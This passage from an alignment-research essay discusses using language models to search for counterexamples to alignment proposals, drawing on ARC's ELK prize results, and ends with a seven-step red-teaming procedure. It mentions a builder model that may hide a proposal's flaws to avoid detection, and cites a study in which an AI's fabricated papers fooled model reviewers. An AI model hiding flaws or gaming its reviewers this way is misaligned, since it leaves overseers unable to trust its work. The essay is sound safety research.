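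Repairing a proposal can also make its flaws harder for the breaker to find. In *The Counterexample Game*, definitions grew to about nine times their original length without becoming more accurate, and Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the models may have treated length as a sign of quality. An alignment proposal that grows in this way becomes a list of exceptions, each aimed at one past failure story. If the chance of a flaw is still 95%, but the longer, more tangled text has cut the breaker's detection rate from 60% to 20%, then finding no counterexample leaves a 94% chance of a flaw.

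If the builder is rewarded when the breaker finds no counterexample, it may deliberately hide a proposal's flaws instead of fixing them. *BadScientist* (2025) tested whether an AI could write fabricated papers that model reviewers would accept. Acceptance rates were high, and reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still recommended accepting it. Adding explicit integrity checks sometimes increased acceptance.

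A loop can also cycle between the same proposals, and ARC's prize results contain the pieces of such a cycle. Some entrants proposed penalising the reporter for reading too many of the predictor's activations. The counterexample was a version of the story about the robber who rigs the camera, which works because the reporter can choose which activations to read. The builder can respond by fixing in advance which activations the reporter may read for each question. But the predictor might store facts in whatever order it inferred them, so no fixed set of locations contains the answer. The natural repair is to let the reporter choose again, which brings back the original counterexample. A model that responded only to the latest objection could alternate between the two versions forever.

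The contest prevents this by requiring a strategy to handle all nine listed features at once. The Alignment Research Center also advised anyone proposing a regulariser to have at least one concrete case with all the features, and to confirm that the regulariser prefers the direct translator there. An automated loop would do better to stop when the builder produces such a case than when the breaker finds no counterexample, because a person can check the case. It would also help to keep one breaker out of the loop and use it only on the final version, as machine-learning researchers keep test data out of training. If the proposal has merely adapted to the breaker it was trained against, the held-out breaker might still find a counterexample.

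### What to do with endless unlikely stories

So far a flaw has meant any valid counterexample, however improbable. Researchers disagree about whether proposals should have to meet that standard. In the discussion of the prize results, Mark Xu of ARC wrote that a full worst-case solution still seemed plausible, and he put the chance at perhaps one in three. He didn't expect ARC to relax the problem until it found a counterexample that looked like a fundamental reason why the problem couldn't be solved. One reader called this a mistake that "locks out the most promising directions". The reader argued that training data always fit more than one model, so a solution has to rely on some structural assumption, and no such assumption will hold for every possible model.

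On the probabilistic view, a counterexample counts in proportion to its likelihood. Suppose a builder's argument assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker describes a case where they all land tails. With ten coins the chance of this is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the outcome is a catastrophe, but with a billion coins it is small enough to ignore. Under the worst-case standard, the breaker wins in both cases unless the builder explicitly adds the assumption and defends it.

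A language model can write many unlikely stories in which an alignment proposal fails, and what a team should ask it for depends on whether any plausible case counts as a counterexample. If so, the stories are useful, but a second valid story against the same proposal adds little to the first. The team should ask for the simplest consistent case that defeats the widest family of proposals, then ask for details until the story either contradicts itself or holds together. The story's likelihood doesn't matter on this view, so asking the model to estimate it would waste effort.

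A long list of stories can mislead people who are estimating probabilities, because it looks like a large risk. A hundred independent stories with a 0.5% chance each would give a 39% chance that at least one happens. But if all hundred need the same unlikely condition, such as the predictor storing its knowledge as a list of sentences, the chance that at least one happens can't exceed the probability of that condition. It helps to ask the model to name the builder's assumption that each story violates and the conditions it shares with other stories. People can then estimate the probability of each condition once, or run an experiment if the condition is testable.

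The builder may also have more than one safety argument. Suppose a proposal has three assumptions and three separate safety arguments, each using a different pair of them. If any one assumption fails, one argument still holds. A story that refutes a single assumption would then reduce the builder's confidence without defeating the proposal, so a team that reasons probabilistically should ask the model for cases in which two assumptions fail together.

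On this view, a clean result means only that the search found no failure likely enough to worry about. That is easier to achieve, but it still isn't easy to trust. Models don't write stories in proportion to how probable they are, so a likely failure may exist even if none of 200 stories describes one.

### A working procedure

The following procedure is for a team that has a proposal and wants a model to attack it. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on alignment proposals. Some steps are based on evidence from other fields, and the rest are suggestions.

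1. **State the proposal precisely, and name the standard.** The Alignment Research Center accepted a broad idea if it came with one very specific instance. One contest entrant insisted that his proposal had no known counterexample, and ARC's side replied with a counterexample to what it took the proposal to be. The entrant said this was a misreading and wrote out the steps, and the reply was that the remaining details could still lead to totally different behaviour. This step rests on experience from the contest, and nobody has measured its effect.

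2. **Measure the breaker with planted flaws.** Include some deletions, and use the same models, prompts and checkers as in the real search. The method has worked on scientific papers, but its use here is a suggestion.

3. **Sample widely.** Use models from several developers before adding runs of the same one, which Litvak's results support. Ask specifically for failures, since *FLAWS* cites earlier work in which GPT-4 found more errors that way than when asked for a general review. It may also help to give each run a different assumption to attack, such as how the predictor stores knowledge or when tampering becomes visible, but that is untested.

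4. **Remove restatements.** Group the stories by the assumption they add to the test case, keep the clearest one in each group, and compare it with the published counterexamples. A known counterexample that works still defeats the proposal, so the team should check those first. This step is a suggestion, and a model can do most of the sorting.

5. **Have a model argue the builder's side.** A fresh copy, which doesn't know who wrote the story, should quote the sentence of the proposal that blocks the failure or point to a contradiction in the test case. This restores the builder's right of reply in the ELK game. Its value for sorting failure stories is a guess, and a false rebuttal could bury a valid story, so the model's reply should lower a story's priority without deleting it.

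6. **Spend expert time on what survives, and on a sample of what didn't.** The evidence for keeping people here is that model judges accept too many bad counterexamples. Reading some rejected stories is a suggestion, and it shows what the earlier steps are throwing away. Suppose 400 stories reduce to 60 distinct ones, and 25 of those survive the builder's reply. Reading the 25 and 20 rejected ones takes about eleven hours at fifteen minutes each, against a hundred hours for all 400.

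7. **If nothing survives, report the search along with the result.** The report should give the models, the number of runs, the detection rate on planted flaws and the standard, so that a reader can do the arithmetic with their own starting odds. This is a suggestion too.

The team can then add detail to the proposal, as Christiano does when he can't tell a failure story, and run the search again with a breaker that has not seen the earlier version. A proposal that survives this could still fail when implemented. Christiano thinks experiments can turn up failures that nobody anticipated or, more realistically, ways that reality doesn't quite match the theory.
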